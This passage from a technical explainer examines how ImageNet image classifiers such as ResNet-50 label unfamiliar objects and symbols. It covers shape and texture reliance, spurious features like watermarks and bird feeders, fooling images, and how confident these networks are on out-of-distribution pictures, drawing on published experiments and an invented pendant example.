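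In their own experiment, they removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disturb shape, they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid (squares about 75 pixels wide) or a six-by-six grid (about 37 pixels) and shuffled the squares. They call the information lost in the three-by-three shuffle "global shape" and the information lost in the six-by-six shuffle "local shape". They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

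| | 75-pixel squares shuffled | 37-pixel squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet, a CNN from 2019 | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on pictures with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

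Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training can greatly reduce this reliance. Their result also qualifies what BagNets suggest. The squares in the fine shuffle are slightly larger than the biggest BagNet patches, so a network that needed only patches of that size should have kept much of its accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, so it probably relies on pieces more than 37 pixels across, though it seldom seems to need the whole outline.

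But the comparison between shape and texture is uneven, because by the paper's own measures the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left about half of the texture. A ResNet-50 that keeps 80% of its accuracy with half the texture might do much worse with none. Shuffling also creates false edges, and smaller squares create more of them. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these transformations remove features only partly and add artefacts, and that modern training includes distortions similar to shuffling, which may inflate the newer networks' scores.

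The cue-conflict test measures which of two conflicting cues determines the label, but a network that follows texture in a conflict might still label images correctly without it. The suppression test measures which cues a network needs to label familiar objects correctly. Neither test used objects from outside the known classes. The conflict images may be the better guide to how networks label such objects, since an unknown object also combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way.

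The balance also depends on what the pictures show. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on satellite images, texture mattered much more, and colour mattered much more on most of the medical image collections they tried.

### Bird feeders, graffiti and flags

The parts of a picture that decide its label can lie outside the object. A spurious feature is something that often appears in a class's training photographs but is not part of the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features that could produce the label by themselves.

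Researchers split each class's logit by feature instead of by position, into 2,048 terms, each a feature's value multiplied by its weight. They then looked for combinations of these terms that varied together across the class's training photographs. One combination for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which were visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs. One researcher inspected ten combinations per class, which took about 13 hours, and a second person checked those marked as spurious. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

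To confirm that these features mattered, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that showed each feature without its object. Four networks labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still labelled them "hummingbird", even though "bee" is one of the 1,000 classes.

They chose these photographs partly because the networks got them wrong, so the photographs don't show how often a feeder causes the error. A small check without such filtering gives a better idea. Given ten new photographs each of feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags, a ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the buildings "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". When Neuhaus and colleagues removed what the spurious combinations added to the logits for those labels, the numbers fell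 to three, four and none, which is good evidence that the combinations were causing many of the errors. However, this ResNet-50 had gone through robust training and was the most affected of the networks they compared.

That comparison used 75 photographs for each of 100 spurious features. The score, called the AUROC, is the chance that a network assigns the class a higher probability on a random test photograph of the class than on a random photograph with only the spurious feature. Guessing would score 50%. The robust ResNet-50 averaged 63%, an ordinary ResNet-50 85%, and the best network with the usual 1,000 labels 92%.

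A classifier can have a high AUROC for a class and still give that label to many images wrongly. One large ConvNeXt had an AUROC of 93% for "quill" but gave that label to more than 70% of the photographs that showed handwriting and no quill. It gave these photographs somewhat lower probabilities than real quills, and AUROC measures only that ranking. Every photograph of ice hockey without a visible puck got the label "puck". Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that the puck is so small in the training photographs that the network never learned it and relies on the players and the rink.

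Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, noticed similar patterns while looking through tens of thousands of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The network also associated feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and wood with nails. Thin radiating lines could be enough for it to label an image "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders). The paper does not report how often each pattern occurred, and the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult photographs.

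### A watermark that means "carton"

Some spurious features are marks added to the photograph, such as watermarks. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, added a transparent watermark in Chinese characters to all 50,000 validation images. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability it gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to 7.6%. Its accuracy on the validation images of cartons, none of which originally had a watermark, rose from 48% to 88%.

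The wording of the watermark hardly seems to matter, since this one just repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut". The watermark lowered the accuracy of all 19 models that Li and colleagues list, by 10.7 percentage points on average, though some of the largest lost only three or four. Even CLIP, which they used without training on ImageNet's labels, got better at recognising cartons with the watermark. The web pictures used to train such models also include watermarked cartons.

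"Carton" probably doesn't account for all of the lost accuracy, because its average probability rose by much less than accuracy fell. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, found that the watermark also affects other classes. They added random strings of seven characters to 998 pictures and checked how each class's score changed in 20 networks. Chinese characters raised the scores of some classes, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and lowered those of others. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese characters. Latin letters mainly raised the scores of classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue.

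*SwordBench* (2026) reports that watermarking pictures with words such as "church" reduces the accuracy of classifiers built on CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, three widely used image models. But the classifiers were trained on watermarked pictures to make them more sensitive to the watermarks, and the benchmark includes only the pairs of class and word that produced a large drop in accuracy. The results are evidence that these models' features register the watermark, but they show little about how much an ordinary classifier would rely on it.

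### A tenth of the pixels

A network can label a picture confidently even when most of its pixels have been removed. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took photographs that Inception v3, a 2015 CNN, had labelled confidently. They blanked out pixels in batches, starting with those that mattered least to the winning class, and found that on average 9% of the pixels were enough to keep confidence at 90% or higher.

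These pixels were often outside the object and near the edge of the picture. They traced the plate and table in a picture of a pizza, included bamboo in one of a giant panda, and lay in the sky in one of a traffic light. The pixels that remain look mostly meaningless to people. In a similar test with small CIFAR-10 photographs, four people who saw only 5% of the pixels chose the correct class out of ten 19% of the time.

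Carter and colleagues argue that the specks contain real patterns that networks learn from the data. New networks trained on only the selected 10% of each ImageNet picture correctly labelled 71% of test pictures reduced in the same way. But the original network's label guided the choice of pixels, so the pattern of gaps may reveal the label, which weakens this evidence. On CIFAR-10, a network correctly labelled 95% of its own selections, but a second network of the same design, trained on full pictures with different random starting weights, correctly labelled only 26% of them.

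The method also finds one set of pixels that is sufficient for the label, but the network may rely on a different set when given the whole picture. For example, the plate may be enough for "pizza", but so may the cheese. Sufficiency is worrying for unknown objects because a photograph of something else on a similar plate could contain enough evidence for the network to label it "pizza".

### What this means for the pendant

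These experiments used other objects, so applying their results to the pendant is an inference. Its outline, its cord and the clothing around it would probably provide different kinds of evidence.

In the invented example, the metal symbol covers six of 49 positions, so it is roughly 80 pixels across. The squares in the coarse shuffle were about that size, and a basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy on the shuffled images, so the network could well respond to much of the symbol's outline. But no class has that outline, so the symbol's curves, points and glints can only raise the scores of classes whose training photographs contained similar pieces, perhaps buckles or the clasps of bolo ties. In a close-up, where the symbol fills the frame, the network would probably depend even more on such pieces and less on the whole shape.

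Unlike a bird feeder, the cord is a good clue for its class, because it is part of a bolo tie. Pendants have cords too, so a network that ignored every spurious feature could still label the pendant "bolo tie".

Clothing is more like the feeder. A collar and neck probably appear in many training photographs of ties, as the edge between suit and neck does for "groom". They may raise the scores for "bolo tie", "bow tie" and "Windsor tie" by similar amounts. The shirt would then help all three outscore "street lamp", but wouldn't determine which of the three scores highest.

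Anyone with access to the logits can test this on a particular photograph by covering one part at a time. In the example, replacing the cord with more clothing would lower each of ten local scores from 24 to 3, and the logit for "bolo tie" from 9 to 4.7. The logit for "necklace", which started at 7, might then be the highest, unless it also depended on the cord. To see whether the network treats the cord and the symbol as independent clues or responds to the combination, one could cover both and compare the drop in the logit with the sum of the drops from covering each alone. The test is only approximate because whatever covers a part is also in the picture and affects the logits.

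## What do classifiers make of symbols, drawings and abstract patterns?

The symbol on the pendant could also appear alone, as lines or a filled shape on a plain background, with no cord, metal or shirt in the picture. No published experiment seems to have counted the labels that an ordinary ImageNet classifier gives to logos, letters or invented symbols. The best evidence comes from pictures that partly resemble them, such as outlines, silhouettes and abstract patterns.

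### Outlines labelled as envelopes

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet and VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, on simplified pictures of objects. Each picture had a correct label on the networks' list, and people recognised the objects easily.

The networks did worst on outlines. VGG-19's first choice was wrong for all 40 outlines, and its top five included the right label for only two. "Envelope" was its first or second choice for 14 of them, and "corkscrew" for 10. Baker and colleagues think it chose "envelope" because the training photographs show white envelopes, some with black writing, and the outlines were also thin black lines on white. They have no explanation for "corkscrew". Other wrong labels, such as "hook" and "safety pin", name thin objects with empty space inside. The network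 may have treated the drawn line as the object itself rather than as the object's edge, which is how people see it.

Filled shapes worked better. Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 40 black silhouettes on white, and it ranked the right label first for 12 and in its top five for 20. The top-five count fell to nine when the silhouettes were red on white, seven when they were white on black, and three when they were reduced to outlines. For a red cannon, its labels included "fire engine". An invented symbol could therefore easily get one label when printed in solid black and another when printed in red or as an outline.

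Some of the wrong labels suggest which aspects of a shape matter. For a bear drawn mostly with straight edges, the top five labels included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". To test which aspects matter, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised and rearranged their parts. The right label stayed in the top five for five of them, although people who saw the scrambled shapes for one second recognised only 23%. When they kept the overall shape but made the edges jagged, VGG-19 recognised none of the six, while people recognised 92%.

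Baker and colleagues conclude that these networks respond to short stretches of edge and have no access to the shape as a whole. Six silhouettes are little evidence for so broad a claim. Scrambling also cut the right label's average probability by more than half, so the arrangement may have mattered somewhat. But the result suggests that a symbol's corners and curls affect the label more than its overall design.

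Material can also outweigh shape. Neither network's top label was correct for any of 20 glass figurines. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass fox "chain", and many of its other labels were for glass or metal kitchen objects. A pendant's metal might influence its label in the same way.

### Drawings of familiar things

Larger tests confirm that networks trained on photographs have trouble with drawings. In 2022, *From photos to sketches* reported that VGG-16 correctly labelled 79% of a set of photographs, 14% of drawings of the same kinds of object and 2% of rougher sketches. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketch-like images with the same classes as the ImageNet validation set and about the same size. A similar set, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, sculptures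 and other renditions of known classes.

Newer CNNs do much better than VGG-16, though they still make many mistakes. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports that its mid-sized convolutional network scored 40.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and 52.0% on ImageNet-R, slightly ahead of a rival with more than twice as many weights. Accuracy on photographs is a poor guide to these scores. In *OverLoCK* (2025), a new CNN beat an earlier network by only 0.4 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet pictures but by 6.3 points on ImageNet-R and 6.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Training also affects these scores. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that CNNs trained to imitate a much larger model did clearly better on ImageNet-R than CNNs of the same design trained on labels, though they were slightly worse on photographs.

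All of these drawings show classes the network was trained on, so the scores measure how often it recognises those classes in an unfamiliar style. If a recent CNN mislabels more than half of such sketches, its label for a sketch of something outside its training classes is even less trustworthy.

### A symbol on a blank page

A few ImageNet-1K classes contain print or graphics, including "web site", "comic book", "crossword puzzle", "street sign", "book jacket", "menu" and "envelope". Printed symbols share flat backgrounds and sharp edges with these classes, which makes them likely candidates for the label. In the watermark experiments, Latin letters made some of the same labels more likely, which fits this guess. Random noise also tends to get the labels of a few patterned classes. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), ResNet-50 labelled 79% of 1,000 noise images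 "window screen".

The blank background can decide the label even though it contains nothing to recognise. ResNet-50 averages over 49 positions, and empty positions count as much as the others. Suppose the lines of a symbol cross 12 positions and leave 37 blank. Let the local score for "envelope" be 8 at blank positions and 6 at positions with lines, and the score for "corkscrew" be 1 and 20. The logits, leaving the positions' effects on one another aside, are then

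envelope: (37 × 8 + 12 × 6) / 49 = 7.5

corkscrew: (37 × 1 + 12 × 20) / 49 = 5.7

The network returns "envelope", mostly because of the paper. If the user crops the picture so that the lines cross 30 positions, the logit for "envelope" falls to 6.8 and the logit for "corkscrew" rises to 12.6. These scores are invented, but anyone can run the same test on a real symbol by changing the margin around it. If the label changes, it depended at least partly on the framing.

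Most research on logos doesn't show which of its original labels a network would give them, because researchers replace those labels with new ones. *DeepLogo* (2015) started with CNNs trained on ImageNet, replaced the 1,000 outputs with 32 classes of logo and trained them further on photographs of those logos. The best versions were right nearly 90% of the time, so such networks can learn to tell logos apart.

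*LoGANv2* (2019) comes closer to a direct test. It used Google's general image-labelling service to give each logo four to eight labels, then grouped the logos by the labels' meanings. The groups separated logo styles poorly, so the labels evidently captured little of the logos' appearance. An ImageNet classifier could behave differently, because Google's service has its own set of labels.

### Patterns made to win a label

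A network can also label a picture with nearly full confidence when people see no object in it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made such "fooling images" for AlexNet and for LeNet, a small CNN that classifies handwritten digits.

Their main method imitates evolution. A program starts with random pictures, changes one slightly and runs the network on the result. If the new picture gets a higher probability for some class than any picture before it, the program keeps it as the best example of that class. The program then makes further changes to the pictures it has kept.

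The program could change each pixel separately, which produced something like television static. It could instead evolve a formula that turned each pixel's position into a colour, which produced regular patterns, often with symmetry or repetition. AlexNet's median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 88% for the patterns but only 22% for the static, even after four times as many rounds of evolution. For 45 classes, though, its confidence in the static reached 99% or more. LeNet gave both kinds of image 99.99% confidence. In a third method, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how each pixel affected the probability of a class and adjusted the pixels to raise it. This also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence for ImageNet classes.

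Many of the regular patterns contained a feature of the class they were made for. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated features often lowered the network's confidence a little, which fits the earlier evidence that such networks add up local clues.

Some patterns kept their label when shown to another network, but most lost it if that network had a different design. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the patterns, though both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. AlexNet gave the intended label to 21% of the patterns made for GoogLeNet, which has a different design, and GoogLeNet did so for 17% of those made for AlexNet. Both rates are far above chance, as there were 1,000 labels to choose from.

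Nguyen and colleagues then added a 1,001st class of 9,000 fooling images and trained a new AlexNet. The median confidence that new patterns could reach fell from 88% to 12%. The same remedy failed for LeNet, even after 15 rounds of adding new fooling images and retraining. People had bred 70 recognisable pictures with the same kind of formula, and the retrained AlexNet put 45 of them into the fooling class. It had evidently learned to detect how a picture was made rather than whether it showed anything familiar.

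These networks are now old, but in *SPOOF* (2025), Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated the experiments on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a simpler method that starts from a black image, changes one random pixel at a time and keeps each change only if it raises the probability of the chosen class. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 classes and the number of tries per class.

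| | Patterns, 2,000 tries | Patterns, 50,000 tries | Static, 8,000 tries | Static, 50,000 tries | Single pixels, 50,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 91% | 99% | 26% | 99.9% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | 52% | 82% | 29% | 80% | 98% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79% | 92% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

ResNet-50 was harder to fool with patterns than AlexNet, but given enough tries, both networks and the transformer were confident about images that meant nothing to people. The single-pixel method changed only 1% to 4% of the picture. The transformer was the easiest to fool with static and single pixels, so replacing convolution did not solve the problem. The transformer, the newest of the three, is a 2020 design, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

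Adding a class for fooling images helped less here. AlexNet's median confidence in new patterns fell only from 91% to 84%, and the single-pixel method still reached at least 97% on all three networks when Gupta and colleagues allowed three times as many tries. The added class did help ResNet-50 with static, lowering its confidence from 80% to 3%. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which had to work with the network's existing features, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole new network. This may explain why Nguyen and colleagues' AlexNet improved so much more.

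The figures in the table show that a network can be highly confident in a label even when a person would not recognise the object in the image. They don't estimate how confident a network would be about a symbol drawn for people, because such a symbol has not gone through thousands of rounds of selection for a high score.

### Ink prints of a tick

*Shared Visual Abstractions* (White, 2019) describes abstract prints that the artist Tom White designed to make classifiers name an object. The prints are closer to symbols, since each consists of a few bold shapes in ink. White's program randomly varies the position, thickness and colour of the strokes and keeps changes that raise the score of a chosen class, such as "cello", "starfish" or "measuring cup". It scores each drawing with several networks at once. White then prints the drawing, photographs the print and gives the photograph to other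 networks.

White used six networks to make the "tick" print, and "tick" was generally the dominant label in those six and in seven others. One of the seven gave the print a higher "tick" score than it gave any of the 50 photographs of ticks in the validation set. Most of Nguyen's patterns lost their label when shown to a network of another design, so requiring a drawing to work on six networks probably favours features that many networks share. White gives such a detailed comparison only for the tick, which may be one of the more successful prints.

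If a few strokes can make 13 networks give the label "tick", an invented symbol with similar strokes might get it too. The symbol would match by accident, whereas White's program searched for strokes that matched.

White also tested whether people could see the objects in the prints. Twelve students matched each of four pairs of prints to one of four words (chicken, tripod, cabbage or starfish), and all of them got every pair right. But the test was easy because the words were so different. *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* (2019) calls the prints "barely-recognizable abstractions of real-world objects", which is probably a fairer description of how they look without a list of answers.

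### Do people see the same resemblance?

The choice of answers is also central to a dispute over Nguyen's fooling images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people 48 of the regular patterns and asked them to guess the label AlexNet had given. When the only alternative was a random label from the same set, people chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time. In another experiment, participants could choose from all 48 labels, and 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. The result was similar when a separate group only had to say what each picture was.

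Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results and objected that the 88% is a share of participants, not of answers. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, one match is expected by chance, so a participant who matched the network on two pictures counted as agreeing with it. By their calculation, about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, and none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half of them.

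In the first of their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each. One group of 100 people chose between the network's label and three random ones. For another 100, the three alternatives were ImageNet labels that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For example, AlexNet labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The table gives the average agreement in both teams' experiments.

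| Experiment | Choices | Chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Firestone: network's label or a random one | 2 labels | 50% | 74% |
| Zhou and Firestone: network's first or second choice | 2 labels | 50% | 62% |
| Zhou and Firestone: every label in the set | 48 labels | 2% | 10% |
| Zhou and Firestone: find the static image that fits a label | 8 images | 12.5% | 29% |
| Dujmović and colleagues: random alternatives | 4 labels | 25% | 50% |
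| Dujmović and colleagues: alternatives with shared features | 4 labels | 25% | 28.5% |

The fall from 50% to 28.5% suggests that people were mostly using features such as colour or curvature to rule out unlikely labels. These features fit several classes, so people seldom had a reason to prefer the one AlexNet had chosen. Agreement with AlexNet also varied greatly between patterns. The pattern for "chainlink fence" looked like a chain-link fence, but for 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was no better than chance.

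In the last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues deliberately picked difficult alternative labels by eye. They argue that the network also had those labels available and still gave its own label more than 99% confidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because Nguyen's program had selected the patterns for high scores from a network, not for human viewers.

Two of their other experiments strengthen their case. In one, they showed people 20 patterns to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People who were offered similar-looking alternatives chose the networks' label slightly less often than expected by chance. In the other, they made new static images for AlexNet and ResNet-18, and people's choices matched the networks' labels no better than chance. So even a label that many networks share may depend on features people don't use.

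Later work has not settled how similar human and machine vision are. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) argues that small image changes designed to mislead networks also affect people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues that even networks trained to resist such changes need not sort images as people do.

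Zhou and Firestone point out that people can distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud may look like a dog, but nobody takes it for one. A classifier can't make this distinction because it has only one score per class. If it labels a curly symbol "corkscrew", then at best the symbol looks more like a corkscrew than like anything else on the list. Experiments by Dujmović and colleagues give reason to doubt even that, because people shown the same picture with plausible alternative labels usually chose a different label.

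## How confident are the wrong labels?

AlexNet labeled some abstract patterns with 99% confidence, but a program had evolved those patterns to get high scores. Ordinary photographs of unfamiliar classes weren't selected this way, and research findings on networks' confidence in labeling them seem to conflict. One paper proves that many networks become almost certain of some class when the input is far enough from the training images. Another finds that networks become less confident as images get stranger. Measurements on ordinary photographs mostly agree with the second paper, though networks are still nearly certain of some wrong labels.

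### Why confidence can grow without limit

After their convolutions, ResNet-50 and many other CNNs apply ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The other steps between the pixels and the logits only multiply by fixed weights, add, average or pick a maximum. For small changes to a picture, each logit is therefore usually a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. When a value inside the network crosses zero, the weights in that sum change. This divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own weights and constants.

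Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what happens when every value in an input x is multiplied by a growing number α. For almost every x, there is a class k for which

exp(zₖ(αx)) / [exp(z₁(αx)) + exp(z₂(αx)) + …] → 1 as α → ∞

The theorem covers networks that use ReLU or its close variant, leaky ReLU. It also requires that no two classes have identical pixel weights in any region, which is almost certainly true of a normally trained network. "Almost every" excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie exactly.

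The proof follows the inputs αx, which lie on a straight line outward from the all-zero input. Each region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so the line can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate:

zₖ(αx) = α × sₖ + aₖ

Here sₖ is the rate for class k and aₖ is a constant. The class with the highest rate eventually has the largest logit, and its gap over the others keeps growing. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so that class's share approaches 100%.

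Suppose there were only two classes, with logits of 2α + 5 for "bolo tie" and 3α − 1 for "necklace". The logits are equal at α = 6. At α = 10 they are 25 and 29, so "necklace" has a probability of 98%. At α = 20 they are 45 and 59, and its probability is more than 99.999%. The pattern in the input is the same throughout, so the near certainty comes only from the input's size.

Photographs can't grow like this because pixel values have a maximum. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, a photograph whose highest value is 0.8 can be multiplied by at most 1.25 and still be a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the theorem does not directly apply to images.

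They also measured the smallest factor α by which random noise had to be scaled for a network to reach 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. When they clipped the scaled noise back to the valid pixel range, each of the four networks still labeled at least 98.7% of the clipped images with more than 95% confidence.

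Valid images can therefore produce the effect, but these ones are very odd. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets nearly nine tenths of the values to full brightness, leaving a mostly white picture with coloured specks. The search also picked the factor for each image to get high confidence, so these percentages can't be used to predict results for ordinary photographs.

### Why confidence usually falls

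In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, and tested them on increasingly unusual inputs. These included noisy and blurred pictures, sketches and paintings of ImageNet classes, clip art of office objects, and medical photographs from other countries.

They measured how unusual a test collection was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training collection. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier did no better than chance, and a score of 1 meant it separated the two perfectly. They then compared each network's predictions with the best prediction that ignores the input. For an image classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. The classes in ImageNet-1K are about equally common, so each gets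 roughly 0.1%.

Predictions were closer to this constant answer on more unusual collections. The trend held for CNNs and a text transformer, and across three losses.

Kang and colleagues traced the trend to shrinking features. A trained layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions in its feature space, and the features of training images lie mostly along those directions. The features of unusual images lie partly outside them, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller values. The values shrink again at later layers, until the output comes mostly from the constants that the network adds to every input. Those constants alone gave predictions close to the average of the training labels. A ResNet-50 showed the same shrinkage on sketches and paintings of ImageNet classes.

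The made-up logits for the pendant show how much the size of the features matters. If the constants in the last layer are zero, doubling the feature vector doubles every logit.

| Feature vector multiplied by | Logits for bolo tie, necklace and chain | Confidence in "bolo tie" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27, 21, 18 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 18, 14, 12 | 98.0% |
| 1 | 9, 7, 6 | 76.4% |
| ½ | 4.5, 3.5, 3 | 7.9% |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.1% |

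The label stays "bolo tie" until the feature vector shrinks to zero, where all 1,000 classes have equal scores. In this example, the vector's direction determines the label, and its length affects only the confidence.

Most of the contradiction arises because the two groups changed the input in different ways. Hein and colleagues increased the size of all the input values, which eventually widens the gaps between logits. Kang and colleagues mostly kept pixel values in their normal range and changed the content so that it matched the weights less well.

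*Exactness at Inference* (2026) also concludes that both results are correct under their own conditions, but not all of its reasons are sound. It argues that softmax outputs cannot grow without limit, but they can get as close to 100% as the theorem requires. It also argues that normalisation layers, which rescale values inside a network, keep those values bounded. This is true of some kinds, but after training, the batch normalisation in ResNet-50 only scales and shifts values by fixed amounts, which does not bound them.

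*Exactness at Inference* adds that falling back to a constant may be more dangerous, because a plausible middling value looks less suspicious than an extreme one. That is a fair concern for a network that estimates a quantity such as age, but for an ImageNet classifier the constant is a top score of about 0.1%, which should make people suspicious.

Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they made small, deliberate changes to MNIST digits to mislead a network, its features grew and its predictions moved further from the constant. Another network estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions moved towards the constant when the faces were blurred, but away from it when they were speckled with noise. The speckled faces were given higher ages, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. An unfamiliar image can evidently produce large features if it contains something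 the network learned to respond to.

These tests are also only indirect evidence about out-of-set images, because nearly all the altered pictures still belonged to a familiar class, as a sketch of a beagle does. The paper's theory covers simplified networks with two classes. It shows that features can easily shrink, but it does not show that they must shrink for every new object.

### Missing familiar features

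Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that new objects get low logits mainly because familiar features are missing, not because the network detects anything new. They trained a CNN on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Pictures of those classes produced an average of about ten features with values above 1, compared with about six for pictures of the four classes left out of training.

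A logit can be low because the features that normally raise it are weak, or because features that lower it are strong. To find out which, Dietterich and Guyer used photographs with each object's outline marked. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and left out seven others, including cats and buses, to use as unfamiliar objects. They identified the features that responded to the object by blurring it in each picture of a familiar kind and leaving the background sharp.

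They then compared each feature's contribution to the highest logit with its usual contribution for that class. In the new picture with the lowest top logit, features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for a loss of 6.2. Features that lower the logit and normally become stronger when the object is blurred accounted for another 1.1. All the other features that responded to the blurring, including those that might have indicated something foreign to the class, accounted for less than 0.2.

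That picture was the most extreme of the 857, but the pattern held across the set. Familiar features that raise the score accounted for nearly all the variation in how new the pictures seemed. In the pictures with the highest logits, these features contributed even more than they usually did for known objects. A new object with enough familiar parts can get a higher score than an average known one, so the hypothesis also explains some confident mistakes.

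Dietterich and Guyer tested three predictions, using the AUROC to measure how well scores rank known classes above new ones:

- Hiding a known object should make it seem new. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 67% to 54%, close to guessing.
- Training on more classes should provide more useful features. With ten known and ten new CIFAR-100 classes, adding the other 80 to the training raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%.
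- The highest logit should work better than the Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't take into account which features matter for which class. On two sets of 1,000 new ImageNet classes, the AUROC was 82% against 63% and 73% against 52%.

All three results matched the predictions. The third is the weakest evidence, because a distance measure can perform poorly for reasons unrelated to familiarity. The 67% for unblurred objects is also low, so in that network many new objects had familiar features to about the same degree as known objects.

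### Averages on ordinary photographs

In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence of an ordinary ResNet-50 on five collections of out-of-set pictures. Nobody had selected these pictures based on a network's scores.

| Pictures | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| ImageNet test images (known classes) | 79.7% |
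| Places (scenes) | 48.3% |
| Textures | 46.5% |
| SUN (scenes) | 46.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied images) | 43.8% |
| iNaturalist (living species) | 35.8% |

ResNet-50 was clearly less confident about all five collections than about known classes, as Kang and colleagues would predict. But its average confidence was still 36% to 48%, which is far above the 0.1% of the constant answer and high for labels that are all wrong.

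Networks with fewer classes were much more confident. Tang and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Its average confidence was 98% on images of its own ten classes, 84% on house numbers, 86% on both textures and CIFAR-100 images, and 77% on classrooms. ResNet-18 trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 averaged 83% confidence on its own classes and between 48% and 57% on similar collections of images from outside them.

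The number of classes may explain part of the difference. If the pendant's classifier had ten classes instead of 1,000, with seven classes rather than 997 at a logit of 0, halving the logits would lower its confidence to 60% instead of 8%, because far fewer other classes would take a share of the total. Warden's crop disease app, which labelled a keyboard as a damaged crop, may have had similarly few classes.

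The tests closest to the case of an invented symbol used digit classifiers. Hein and colleagues gave handwritten letters to a network trained on MNIST, and its average confidence was 82%. Tang and colleagues also got 82% in their own test eight years later. Letters that look just like digits, such as O and 0, probably raise the average.

Not every small network seems this confident. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) describes a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without its trucks, and reports that the classifier was "rarely overconfident in the wrong class" when shown a truck. But the paper gives only a few examples, including a truck that got a confident wrong label, and it gives no count of such errors.

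### The confident minority

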